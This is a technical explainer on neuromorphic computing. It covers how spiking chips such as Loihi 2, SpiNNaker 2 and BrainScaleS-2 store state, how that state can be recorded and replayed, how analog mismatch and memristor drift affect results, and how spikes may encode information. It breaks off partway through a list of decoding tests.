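# Neuromorphic computing: how to find out what brain-inspired systems store, recall and compute

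## What neuromorphic systems are and where they keep information

Neuromorphic computing is a branch of computer engineering that takes the nervous system as its model. Its chips contain or simulate large numbers of simple units, called neurons, which send one another brief all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes. In a spiking neural network, each neuron accumulates input over time and sends a spike when that input reaches a threshold. Each connection between two neurons, called a synapse, has a synaptic weight, which sets how strongly a spike affects the receiving neuron. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, coined the word "neuromorphic" in the late 1980s for analog circuits that imitated nervous tissue. The largest machines now have room for billions of neurons.

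A neuromorphic system differs from a conventional computer mainly in where it keeps its memory. A conventional computer holds data in memory chips, moves them to a processor for each calculation and moves the results back. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, the Manchester researcher Oliver Rhodes said that a brain has no separate memory store and holds its memories in the tuning of connections across the network. Neuromorphic chips copy this by giving each small processing core its own memory for the neurons and synapses it handles. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a paper on learning in neural computation, treats placing memory beside processing as the field's defining property. Most of the chips also work only when something happens. Rhodes's group, for example, puts processors to sleep until spikes arrive. Both features save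 energy, though Rhodes added that keeping memory local restricts which algorithms the hardware can run.

In its simplest form, an ordinary artificial neural network, the kind used in an image classifier, passes numbers from layer to layer. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function and retains nothing afterwards. A spiking unit, by contrast, carries a running total from one moment to the next, so its output depends on when its inputs arrived as well as how large they were. Ordinary networks also tend to be trained first and then used with fixed weights, whereas some neuromorphic systems keep changing their weights as they run.

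Researchers disagree about what counts as neuromorphic. Indiveri (2021), in *Introducing "Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering"*, traced how the word spread from Mead's analog circuits to digital chips, then to new memory devices and algorithms. Some people reserve it for close imitation of biology, down to the chemistry of the synapse. Others apply it to any circuit that multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights, which would include much ordinary AI hardware. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) includes spikes in its definition, but Jordan, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic architectures as numerical solvers for computational neuroscience*, converted a spiking design into one whose units exchange multi-bit numbers and called the result "a spikeless neuromorphic system". The label is therefore a poor guide to how a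 chip stores information. Neuromorphic systems usually use spikes, but the safest feature to expect is memory placed beside computation.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most spiking chips implement some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has one changing quantity, the membrane potential V, which is the running total of input that the unit holds between spikes. At each time step the unit keeps a fraction b of the old total and adds the new input:

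V(t+1) = bV(t) + I(t)

I(t), the weighted input, is the sum of the weights of all connections on which a spike has just arrived. When V reaches the threshold, the unit sends a spike and V returns to zero. Because b is less than 1, part of V leaks away at every step.

Take b = 0.9, a threshold of 1, a starting potential of zero and a constant input of 0.3.

| Step | Calculation | Membrane potential | Spike |
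|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.3 | 0.3 | no |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 | 0.57 | no |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.3 | 0.813 | no |
| 4 | 0.9 × 0.813 + 0.3 | 1.03 | yes, then reset to 0 |

The cycle then repeats, with a spike every four steps. A constant input of 0.2 gives a spike every seven.

Weak input may never produce a spike. Under a constant input I, the potential after n steps without a spike is I(1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b). As n grows, bⁿ shrinks towards zero and the potential approaches I/(1 − b), which is ten times the input when b = 0.9. With an input of 0.09, the potential therefore levels off at 0.9, and with any constant input below 0.1 it never reaches the threshold.

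A silent unit can still hold information in its potential. With a constant input of 0.05, the potential settles near 0.5. An extra input of 0.6 then raises it to about 1.1 and causes a spike, while the same input to a unit at rest causes none. Someone recording only spikes could not tell the two units apart until the extra input arrived.

The leak determines how long this trace lasts. At b = 0.9, the effect of a single input falls below half after seven steps and below one per cent after 44. A spike erases the total by resetting the potential to zero, so in the worked example only the time of the spike remains as a record of the four inputs before it. Some designs instead subtract the threshold from the potential, which would preserve the surplus of about 0.03.

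*Spike-based neuromorphic computing* (Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a real neuron's resting potential as about −70 millivolts, its typical threshold as −55 and its peak during a spike as about +40. These values depend on ion channels that open and close with voltage. The integrate-and-fire model leaves out the ion channels but keeps the accumulation, the threshold and the reset.

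The update rule approximates a differential equation in which the potential decays continuously with time constant τ. Jordan and colleagues classify today's digital spiking chips as forward Euler solvers, which use the simplest method for advancing such an equation in steps of length h. For this neuron, the method gives b = 1 − h/τ, so b = 0.9 means a step one-tenth as long as the time constant. Shorter steps approximate the equation more closely, but each update rounds the result, and the accumulated rounding error grows in proportion to 1/h. Two chips running the same network with different step lengths or precision can therefore hold slightly different potentials, and near the threshold that difference determines whether the neuron spikes.

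### Where the state sits

Jordan and colleagues separate a network's states, such as membrane potentials, from its parameters, such as synaptic weights. On a chip that learns while it runs the parameters change too, and predicting its behaviour takes both. "State" in the wider sense means everything in a running system that affects what it does next. In a spiking system it can sit in these places:

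- Synaptic weights hold most of what a network has learned, and they last until something rewrites them. The pattern of connections belongs with them, since a missing connection also shapes the output.
- Membrane potentials hold a fading record of recent input, over a few dozen steps in the example above.
- Connection delays set how many steps a spike takes to arrive. Suppose two connections with weights of 0.55 lead to the neuron in the example. Two spikes that arrive together bring it to 1.1 and trigger a spike; two that arrive two steps apart bring it only to 0.9955. Lengthening one delay by three steps makes the unit respond to a different timing of its inputs, with every weight unchanged. A method of locating sounds that engineers took from the barn owl depends on this kind of coincidence.
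- Thresholds can move. In one model that Gebregiorgis and colleagues describe, a moving threshold adapts and so alters how often the neuron fires, which makes its current value a trace of past activity. Many models also have a refractory period, a short rest after each spike, and the time left in it is one more stored quantity.
- Short-lived synaptic variables strengthen or weaken a connection for a while after use and then fade, leaving the long-term weight as it was. Some learning rules keep similar traces of recent spikes at each synapse.
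- Spikes in transit have left one unit and not yet reached another. Digital chips commonly send each spike as a packet with 16 to 32 bits of routing information. Some packets carry a number as well, which stretches the idea of an all-or-nothing pulse.

A neuron's response depends on its current state as well as its weights. If two copies of the example neuron receive an input of 0.3, one with a potential of 0.813 and the other at zero, only the first sends a spike. A snapshot, which is a stored copy of the system's state at one moment, is incomplete if it leaves out the packets still travelling between cores, and a system restarted from it may behave differently from the original.

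On programmable chips, interpreting the stored numbers also requires knowing the program. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) describes how Intel's research chip Loihi 2 lets users write the neuron's update rule in microcode, with arithmetic, branching and spike generation. The same stored value may therefore be a membrane potential under one program and something else under another.

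### Digital, mixed-signal and memristor hardware

Loihi 2, the standard current example of a digital neuromorphic chip, has 128 cores and supports up to about one million neurons and 120 million synapses. According to *Robust PnP on a Neuromorphic Processor for Object Pose Estimation* (2026), its synapses use 8 bits and its neurons' internal states up to 24, so a weight can take 256 values and a membrane potential almost 17 million. In modern digital designs of this type, the cores synchronize on a common time step, which makes execution deterministic. The same starting state and input give the same result, so faults are much easier to reproduce. SpiNNaker, a digital family that began at Manchester, instead simulates its neurons in software on large numbers of small ARM processors.

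A mixed-signal chip computes with analog voltages or currents and sends its spikes digitally. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg, is the current example. *Neuromorphic Computing*, a page from EBRAINS, the European research infrastructure that offers access to the BrainScaleS machines, describes physical emulations of neurons, synapses and plasticity with digital connections between them. In an analog neuron, the membrane potential is an actual voltage and the leak is a current, so neither is a stored number until someone measures it. Analog circuits also pick up noise and vary from one to the next, so two neurons with identical settings may behave slightly differently, and a network tuned on one chip may need retuning on another. Jordan and colleagues count robustness against noise and variation among the reasons for the move to digital designs over the past decade.

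A memristor is a device that stores a weight in its own material, as an electrical resistance that depends on its past input. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) says memristors are suited to act as synapses because they are tiny, can take many resistance levels and retain them without power. Engineers arrange the devices in a grid. A voltage on each row drives a current through each device in proportion to its conductance (the inverse of resistance), and the currents add up along the columns. The grid therefore multiplies inputs by weights without fetching the weights from elsewhere.

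A chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published in *Science* in July 2026, stores its network weights as conductance levels in a 0.28-square-millimetre array of phase-change memristors. Conductance in such devices drifts over time, which engineers normally regard as a defect. Yang Yuchao's team found the drift predictable within a certain time window and used it to carry out part of the calculation, according to Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026). Each iteration took 2.12 milliseconds, and the chip reconstructed the folded surface of the brain up to 478 times as fast as a graphics processor. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) identifies the processor as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020. Neither report describes the chip as spiking, so it counts as neuromorphic only on the looser definitions.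 The idea of a stored value is also harder to apply to this chip, because the conductance that holds the information changes by design while the chip computes.

### How a network gets its weights

Training with an approximate gradient adapts backpropagation, the usual method of deep learning, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Spikes make this calculation difficult because a small change in a unit's potential usually doesn't affect whether it spikes, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. At the threshold, the output jumps and no gradient exists. Programmers therefore keep the real spikes when they run the network forwards, but calculate the gradient as if the output followed a smooth curve that is steepest near the threshold. The slope of this curve is called a "surrogate gradient". They usually train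 the network on conventional hardware and then load the finished weights onto the chip.

Conversion starts from an ordinary network that already performs its task. Programmers rescale its weights and replace each unit with a spiking one whose firing rate represents the original unit's output. A neuron works well for this if it has no leak and subtracts its threshold after each spike. A constant input of 0.3 then produces three spikes in ten steps. Greater precision takes more steps, because a count of spikes over T steps can take only T + 1 values. Reproducing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number therefore takes 255 steps. Jordan and colleagues attribute the gains of faster versions to coarser values and to training that accounts for them.

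In the remaining route, local plasticity, the network learns on the chip. Plasticity is change in a connection caused by the activity of the units it joins, and a local rule uses only information available at that connection, such as the timing of spikes on either side. Loihi 2 and BrainScaleS-2 both have on-chip plasticity, but IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip had none. The route matters to an investigator because a network trained or converted elsewhere has a master copy of its weights outside the chip, while after on-chip learning the only current copy may be inside the hardware.

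Some networks are not trained. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* derives its inhibitory connections from correlations between the features in a fixed dictionary, and simulations of animal nervous systems take their wiring from anatomy.

### Uses and size in 2026

Rhodes told Scallan that researchers use neuromorphic systems for AI tasks and for modelling nervous systems. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) simulates a worm's nervous system. It cites earlier work that put a model of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, onto 12 Loihi 2 chips. Engineering uses in 2026 included using Loihi 2 to estimate the position and orientation of objects. A demonstration in EBRAINS's *From sound to movement* used BrainScaleS-2 to turn analog sensor signals into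 movement in real time.

Larger machines went mainly to research centres. Leipzig University ordered a SpiNNaker2 system of about 650,000 cores for drug discovery (Silicon Saxony, *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System*, 2025). Sandia, a US national laboratory, deployed a SpiNNaker2 system for research related to nuclear deterrence (Sandia, 2025). The maker, SpiNNcloud, has since renamed itself Sparxity. According to Peddie's *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (2026), the company had installed 656,640 cores at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany by November 2026. The company says the design speeds up optimization and certain numerical problems and reduces the energy used in machine learning.

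Two neuromorphic machines have each been called the largest. Live Science's *China's Darwin Monkey is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* reports that Darwin Monkey has 960 chips with up to 2.35 million neurons each, or about 2.26 billion in all, and runs on 2,000 watts. It overtook Intel's Hala Point, which according to Intel has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. The Technical University of Dresden's *Dresden Science Night 2026* (2026) calls the university's SpiNNaker2 machine the largest. EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action* reported that this machine has about 35,000 chips and over five million cores, but its neuron count is uncertain. eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* estimated 5 billion by assuming 1,000 neurons per core, while TU Dresden (2024) listed 10 billion for the same five million cores. The higher figure may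 be for the full design of ten million cores, half of which Dresden built. Either figure would put the Dresden machine ahead of Darwin Monkey. Analog machines are far smaller. EBRAINS describes plans to link at least 120 BrainScaleS-2 chips, with about 61,000 neurons in total.

All these figures are capacities, and the networks people run can fall well short of them. By its nominal limits, a single Loihi 2 chip can hold several times as many neurons as the fruit fly model has and twice as many synapses, but the researchers who ran the model needed 12 chips.

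## Recording what happens inside a running chip

To explain what a neuromorphic system is doing, an investigator needs a record of its spikes, membrane potentials and weights. Recording all of them can slow the network, fill its memory or overload the link that carries data off the chip, so the first step is to decide what to record and check whether the hardware allows it.

### How much data a full record produces

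Suppose a network has one million neurons, and each has 1,000 synapses and fires 10 times a second. Each spike record needs the neuron's number and the time, which fit easily in 8 bytes.

| Record | Calculation | Amount | Over a link of 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spikes | 1,000,000 × 10 × 8 bytes | 80 MB per second | takes 64% of the link |
| All potentials, every millisecond | 1,000,000 × 1,000 × 2 bytes | 2 GB per second | needs 16 such links |
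| One snapshot of the weights | 1,000,000 × 1,000 × 1 byte | 1 GB | takes 8 seconds |

Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) report in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* that the chip's Ethernet port runs at 1 gigabit per second, so the last column shows what one port could carry. At nominal capacity, a network with a billion synapses would need at least nine Loihi 2 chips. More chips may provide more links, but the separate records then need a common clock.

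Potentials make up most of the data, at 7.2 terabytes per hour compared with 288 gigabytes for the spikes. The weights are a smaller problem unless the network is still learning. If it is, they change during the eight seconds it takes to copy them, so the snapshot mixes old and new values unless someone pauses the chip. The 10 billion spike arrivals per second at the synapses don't need to be recorded separately, because they can be calculated from the spikes, the wiring and the delays.

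### What Loihi 2 gives up

Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran the fruit-fly brain model on 12 chips. Each chip held about 11,500 neurons on average but had only 992 spike counters, which sit on conventional processors embedded in the chip. Of these counters, 224 can also store a number that arrives with the spike. To work around this limit, the team gave each core one of the counters that can store a number and had every neuron send its index with each spike.

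When several spikes reach one counter in the same time step, it counts them all but keeps only the last index. The team could therefore tell how many spikes had no recorded sender, but not which neurons had sent them. These made up less than 0.1% of spikes, but only about 0.3% of the neurons were active. If all 138,000 neurons had fired at random 10 times a second and been spread evenly over the cores, the same setup would have failed to record the sender of about 5% of spikes with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and about 36% with steps of one millisecond.

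The counters also slow the network considerably, because the cores have to synchronize with the embedded processors. Wang and colleagues switched them off when they measured speed, so their best time, 12.4 milliseconds for one second of simulated activity, comes from runs without spike recording. A faster route over Ethernet existed, but Intel had not yet released it for general use.

The first Loihi also had this problem. *Solving a steady-state PDE using spiking networks and neuromorphic hardware* (2020) reports that continuous readout slowed the simulation "dramatically" on that chip. The researchers instead accumulated their counts in the potentials of neurons with no leak and read those once at the end. This works for totals but loses the order of events. *Adding numbers with spiking neural circuits on neuromorphic hardware* (2025) lists monitoring overhead among the constraints that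 algorithm designers must plan for on Loihi 2.

Each core has hardware counters for synaptic operations, synaptic memory reads and neuron updates, which give a rough picture of activity. According to *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026), these counts cannot show communication between cores, because messages take various paths. The counts also don't identify individual neurons.

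Membrane potentials can also be read, and their resolution depends partly on the firing threshold the programmer chooses. The worm simulation in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* used a threshold of 131,071, the highest the chip accepts, so that the potential could take as many whole-number values as possible below it. With a threshold of 100, the same neuron would have only 100 such values between zero and firing.

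Reading the weight memory may not reveal the wiring. To save space, Wang and colleagues let source neurons share one entry in a target neuron's synaptic memory if their connections had the same weight and delay. This cut the maximum number of incoming entries per neuron from 10,356 to 165. Someone who copied that memory would find the weights, but would also need the routing data stored on the sending cores to tell which neurons used them.

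### What SpiNNaker 2 gives up

SpiNNaker 2 is easier to read because it runs its neurons as ordinary software. Each of its 152 cores keeps its neurons' parameters, states and weights in 128 kilobytes of local memory. Scholze and colleagues describe host software that can read the chip's registers and memory by address. Copying all 19.8 megabytes of on-chip memory through the Ethernet port takes at least 0.16 seconds, or about 160 one-millisecond time steps, so the cores must stop to get a consistent snapshot.

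Continuous recording uses memory that the network also needs. In *Dynamic neural manifolds for flexible closed-loop control on neuromorphic hardware*, Von Seeler, Tetzlaff and Lehr (2026) calculated that recording one internal value from each of 32 neurons would fill a core's memory in 1,000 steps, or one second. *Efficient Deployment of Spiking Neural Networks on SpiNNaker2 for DVS Gesture Recognition* (2025) notes that a core may not have room for both its synapses and a long record of spikes. Scholze and colleagues had a similar problem with a gesture-recognition network. Storage for spikes ran out after 1,000 steps, so they tested the network on one second of each gesture, although the gestures last about six seconds. It scored 92.04%, compared with 94.0% for the original network on the full gestures.

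Streaming the spikes to a host computer removes the time limit. Von Seeler and colleagues used an extra core to collect the spikes, which delayed each one by one step. They received up to about 270 spikes per millisecond, more than enough for their ring of 500 neurons, and expected better buffering to raise that rate. But the million-neuron example produces 10,000 spikes per millisecond, and even one SpiNNaker 2 chip at its stated capacity of 150,000 neurons would produce 1,500 at the same firing rate.

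Spikes can also fail to reveal a neuron's internal state. In von Seeler's network, each neuron holds an internal rate r between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule makes it spike once every 2/r steps, rounded up to a whole number. Rates of 0.7 and 0.9 give about 2.86 and 2.22, which both round up to 3. Two neurons with these rates therefore spike at the same interval, and they can be distinguished only by recording the rates themselves.

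### When a run can be replayed exactly

On a deterministic chip, an investigator can record just the starting state and the inputs, then use a simulator to recompute the potentials and everything else that follows. For the million-neuron network, this means recording about one gigabyte at the start, plus the inputs, instead of 2 gigabytes per second. The simulator must use the same arithmetic, rounding and random numbers as the chip and deliver every spike in the same time step.

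*Brian2Loihi* (2021) describes software that emulates the first Loihi chip's integer arithmetic, including its rounding away from zero. In a test with 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons, every spike matched the chip's over 100,000 steps. The recorded membrane potentials differed briefly after each spike because Loihi uses the same register to store the potential and to count down the neuron's rest period. This difference didn't affect the network, but someone who didn't know about the register's second use would misread the countdown as a membrane potential.

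Exact replay works even though the cores do not share a clock. According to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), the cores of Loihi 2 compute and communicate asynchronously but keep to a common time step by barrier synchronization, so no core starts the next step until all have finished the current one. Spikes may arrive in a different order on each run, but whole numbers give the same sum in any order. The order would matter if the running total had a cap. With a cap of 127, 100 + 50 − 60 gives 67, because the total stops at 127 before the subtraction, while 100 − 60 + 50 gives 90.

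Researchers often use a weaker test. Wang and colleagues drove their fly model with random input, so they compared each neuron's average firing rate over ten runs with its average in a reference simulation. Some rates were too high and others too low. The team traced this to two approximations, one in how input reached the stimulated neurons and one in the weights. They had to cap 1,091 extreme weights, 0.007% of the total, to fit the chip's format, and this alone visibly changed some neurons' firing rates. A simulation with both approximations reproduced the chip's average rates, though equal averages don't show that individual spikes occurred at the same times.

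The worm study also compared the chip with a simulation, neuron by neuron. It compared potentials using a correlation, which measures whether two traces rise and fall together. For spikes, it checked whether the chip's output was closer to the simulation's than to that of a random process with the same firing rate. The spike test is easy to pass, and a network could pass it while getting many individual spikes wrong.

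Runs on SpiNNaker 2 are not guaranteed to replay exactly. A timer wakes the chip's cores at each step, and each core processes the spikes that arrived during the previous step. Scholze and colleagues warn that cores may fall out of sync when they are overloaded. A late spike then counts towards a later step, which can change whether the receiving neuron reaches its threshold.

A longer time step reduces this risk. In the gesture network, many cores needed close to two milliseconds per step at the chip's low-power setting, so the team made each step three milliseconds long. At the higher-power setting, one millisecond was enough. Accuracy was 92.04% at both settings, but the spikes may still have differed. Random numbers can also prevent replay. Each core has a pseudorandom generator, which repeats its sequence when given the same starting value. The chip also has a generator that draws on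 physical noise, and its output can be replayed only if someone records it.

Recording can disturb a run, and the effect depends on how the chip keeps time. With barrier synchronization, recording makes each step take longer but doesn't change the order of the steps. On a chip driven by timers, recording can make a busy core miss its deadline and so alter the activity under study. The slowdown also matters on a synchronized chip that controls a robot, because the robot's surroundings keep moving and the chip receives different inputs.

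### Reading analog neurons

BrainScaleS-2 stores only part of its state as numbers. The chip has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapse circuits. Each weight has 6 bits, so a digital copy of all the weights takes 96 kilobytes. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes how the chip collects all spikes digitally and can send them out for recording. But the circuits run about a thousand times faster than biological neurons. If all 512 neurons fired at the equivalent of 10 times a second, they would produce about five million spikes per second of laboratory time, half as many as the million-neuron network.

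Each column of the chip has an 8-bit (256-level) analog-to-digital converter that measures membrane voltages, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025). In *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* (2020), researchers used these converters to record 256 neurons in parallel. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) reports that the first BrainScaleS could sample only 12 membrane voltages at once from a wafer of 384 chips. The newer chip also has a separate converter that gives finer resolution in both time and voltage but records single neurons.

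Some quantities remain hidden even when a neuron's voltage is known. BrainScaleS-2 neurons have an adaptation current, which increases after each spike and makes the next one less likely. Two neurons at the same voltage can therefore respond differently to the same input. A snapshot of the chip can record the weights exactly, but the voltages only as rounded measurements.

A circuit reads a memristor's conductance by applying a known voltage and dividing the resulting current by it. The voltage has to be small, because a larger one would change the conductance. The currents in each column of an array add up, so reading individual weights requires driving the rows one at a time, which is slower and interrupts normal operation.

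### Mismatch, noise and drift

Analog circuits differ because manufacturing gives each transistor slightly different properties. Engineers call this device mismatch, and it is one reason two chips with the same program can behave differently.

A 5% difference in threshold between circuits can have almost no effect in one test and a large effect in another. An analog neuron under constant input approaches a final voltage V∞. It reaches its threshold θ after a time T = τ ln(V∞/(V∞ − θ)), where τ is the time constant of the leak. Suppose mismatch raises the threshold from 1 to 1.05. The neuron then takes 6% longer to fire with strong input (V∞ = 3) and 29% longer with weaker input (V∞ = 1.1). At V∞ = 1.04, a neuron with the original threshold fires, but one with the raised threshold never does.

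Noise changes the result from one run to the next on the same chip. *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations* (2023) names heat and interference from neighbouring circuits among its sources, so a neuron tested alone may behave differently when the circuits around it are active. Readout adds more noise. In *Accelerated physical emulation of Bayesian inference in spiking neural networks* (2018), researchers measured how a neuron on the first BrainScaleS responded to a single incoming spike. They averaged 375 repetitions and smoothed the result to remove the readout noise. If the noise was independent each time, averaging alone reduced it about 19-fold. This method works only for responses that researchers can trigger repeatedly.

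Memristors vary more fundamentally, because many store their state in a thin conductive filament that forms partly at random. Bakhit (2026) says that variation between devices, and between successive cycles of the same device, substantially limits the accuracy of computation. Someone who copied every conductance in such an array and later wrote the values back would get an approximation of the original network.

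Phase-change memristors have a further problem. As Tang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-free memory material for wide-temperature neuromorphic computing*, explain, these devices mix glassy and crystalline regions, and the proportion sets their resistance. The glassy part slowly relaxes after programming, which lowers the conductance. The decline usually follows a power law:

G(t) = G₀(t/t₀)^(−ν)

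G₀ is the conductance at a reference time t₀, and ν sets the speed of the drift. With ν = 0.05, the conductance falls by 11% each time the elapsed time grows tenfold, and by 43% between one second and one day after programming. Multiplying all outputs by one factor would correct the error if every device drifted equally. But if two devices start with equal weights and have ν values of 0.04 and 0.06, one weight is about 26% larger than the other after a day, and no common factor can make them equal again.

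In one experiment, engineers trained a network with more than 170,000 phase-change synapses to produce spikes at set times. More than 85% of the spikes in a 1,250-millisecond pattern came within 25 milliseconds of their targets. Imprecise programming and drift were the main limits on accuracy. Rescaling the whole array let the network keep what it had learned for considerably longer. The material that Tang and colleagues describe as drift-free may eventually remove part of the problem.

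### A chip that computes with drift

"A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors", published in *Science*, describes the phase-change chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which uses drift to compute. A neural dynamical system combines a neural network with differential equations, which a computer solves in many small steps. The solver has to find a size for each step that is small enough to avoid errors but large enough not to waste time. According to TrendForce's *Chinese Researchers Developed the World’s First Phase-Change Memristor-Based Neural Dynamical System Chip*, the team mapped this search onto the gradual change in the devices' conductance.

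Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) mentions both "in-memory computing" and "conductance-drift" arrays, which an investigator would need to treat differently. Drift is an error in a stored weight, where the useful quantity is the value originally programmed. In a drift array, the change in conductance is part of the calculation, so a reading means little without the time since programming, and a snapshot would have to include that time for each device.

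The method depends on predictable drift, but neither account gives the drift rate or how much it varies between devices. Without both figures, an outsider can't judge how closely a second chip would reproduce the first one's calculations.

### Calibration and training with the chip in the loop

To reduce mismatch, an engineer calibrates each circuit by applying a known input, recording the membrane potential and adjusting the circuit's settings until the potential behaves as intended. On BrainScaleS-2, each neuron has its own 10-bit settings, each with 1,024 possible values. Several settings interact, so searching by hand is slow.

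*Reproduction of AdEx dynamics on neuromorphic hardware* (2024) uses simulation-based inference for this search. In general, the method tries many combinations of settings, records what each produces and trains a model to work backwards from a recording to the settings that could have caused it. The result is a range of settings with probabilities attached. A single best answer would hide from an investigator that different settings may produce nearly the same recording.

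A calibrated neuron has passed the tests the engineer chose, but it may behave differently at another temperature, under a different input or beside more active neighbours. Its circuits may also change with age. As the calculation above shows, a threshold error that is barely noticeable under strong input can silence the neuron under weak input.

Training with the chip in the loop instead corrects the behaviour of the whole network. In *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, the researchers ran each input on the BrainScaleS-2 chip and recorded the spikes and potentials. Software then used these recordings to calculate how each weight should change, and wrote the new weights back to the chip. Because the recordings came from the real circuits, training could compensate for mismatch that nobody had measured.

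Training with the chip in the loop makes the weights harder to interpret. If a task needs a weight of 40 but one synapse circuit delivers only 80% of its nominal current, training may settle on 50 to compensate. Someone reading the weights would see a stronger connection and could not tell that the extra 10 only offsets a weak circuit. On a second chip, where that circuit works normally, the same weight would be 25% too strong. To separate what the network learned from these corrections, an investigator would have to measure the circuits one by one, which training in the loop lets engineers skip.

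## Finding out how spikes carry information

Spikes may carry information in how often a neuron fires, when it fires, or which neurons fire together. Researchers call the feature that carries the information a neural code. An investigator who assumes the wrong code may find nothing in the recording, or find information that the network never uses.

### The candidate codes

The leaky neuron with b = 0.9 and a threshold of 1 spikes earlier and more often when its input is larger. Over ten time steps, it spikes at steps 4 and 8 with a constant input of 0.3, at steps 5 and 10 with 0.25, and only at step 7 with 0.2.

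- A rate code uses the number of spikes in a window. It separates 0.2 from the other two inputs, which both give two spikes.
- Time to first spike separates all three inputs, and later spikes add nothing to it. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) applies this code to language models.
- Order of firing compares neurons. If three neurons receive the three inputs at once, the one with the strongest input fires first. A receiving neuron doesn't need to know when the input began.
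- Phase is the position of a spike within the cycle of a background rhythm. With a cycle of five steps, spikes at steps 2 and 7 have the same phase. *Synaptic facilitation and learning of multiplexed neural signals* notes that computing has made little use of phase codes, though some associative memories store patterns this way.
- Synchrony means that particular neurons spike at the same time, or within a few milliseconds of each other.
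- A population code spreads information over many neurons, each of which responds to a broad range of inputs, so no single neuron identifies the input.

These codes can occur together, as *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* points out. A population can use counts or exact times, for example.

A code with n equally likely values carries log₂ n bits. If a neuron can spike at most once per step, ten steps allow the following:

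| Feature of one neuron's spikes | Possible values | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Number of spikes | 11 (0 to 10) | 3.46 bits |
| Time of first spike | 11 (ten steps, or no spike) | 3.46 bits |
| Phase, with one spike in each of two five-step cycles | 25 | 4.64 bits |
| Full pattern of spikes | 1,024 | 10 bits |

The spike count and the time of the first spike can carry the same maximum amount of information, but the count needs five spikes on average to reach it, while the first-spike code needs at most one. Ten neurons that each spike once, all at different steps, can fire in 3,628,800 different orders, so their firing order can carry up to 21.8 bits, or about 2.2 bits per neuron.

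The gap between the number of possible spike counts and the number of possible spike patterns widens as the time window lengthens. In *Beyond Rate Coding*, Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025) write that a window of k milliseconds, with spikes accurate to one millisecond, allows k + 1 counts but 2ᵏ patterns. They add that noise and the difficulty of decoding so many patterns keep real systems below the maximum.

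These figures also fall when some patterns or counts occur more often than others. If a neuron has an even chance of firing at each of ten steps, every pattern is equally likely, but the counts cluster around five and the count carries only 2.71 bits. *STF* (2025), a paper on spiking transformers, counted about 490 million eight-step patterns and found that 34% contained no spikes. That alone limits the average information per pattern to about 6.2 of the possible 8 bits.

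### What the design already reveals

The rule for reading a network's output narrows down how its spikes could carry information. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) describes two common rules, which choose either the class whose output neuron spikes most or the one whose neuron spikes first. Under the first rule, the last layer uses a rate code by definition, although earlier layers may still use timing.

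The training method also affects how spikes carry information. According to Gebregiorgis and colleagues, converting a conventional network into a spiking one usually produces a rate code, whereas training with surrogate gradients lets the network use rates, timing or both, depending on the task.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks*, give the rate reading a mathematical basis. They studied leaky neurons that subtract their threshold after each spike, and proved that the network's output continually moves towards that of a corresponding ordinary network. The output here is a running average of the spikes:

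y(t+1) = (1 − 1/τ)y(t) + s(t)/τ

s(t) is 1 if the neuron spikes and 0 otherwise. With τ = 10, the latest spike contributes 0.1 to the average and a spike nine steps earlier contributes 0.039. Even this rate code therefore depends loosely on time, and a decoder that weighted all ten steps equally would miss part of it.

Under steady input, the average ends up within 1/(τ(1 − γ)) of the ordinary network's value, provided γ is below 1. Here γ compares the strength of the connections between units with the threshold and the leak. If γ = 0.5 and τ = 10, the error can be as large as 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so exact spike timing could still matter. If τ = 100, the error is at most 0.02. The theorem therefore gives much stronger support to the view that spike rates carry the information when the leak is slow (large τ) than when it is fast.

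A quick way to check whether the timing of spikes in a recording carries information is to compare the spikes at different time steps. If each step is nearly the same as the last, the exact times add little information. *Latency Coding for Efficient and Low-Latency Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) made this comparison for image classifiers. In the rate-coded network, the similarity between almost any two steps was between 0.7 and 1.0, while the similarities were much lower in a network that used latency coding.

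### Decoders and altered spikes

A fuller test has three steps:

1. Train one decoder on each neuron's spike count and another on the exact spike times. Test both on examples that neither has seen. If the second does better, the times contain information that the counts lack.
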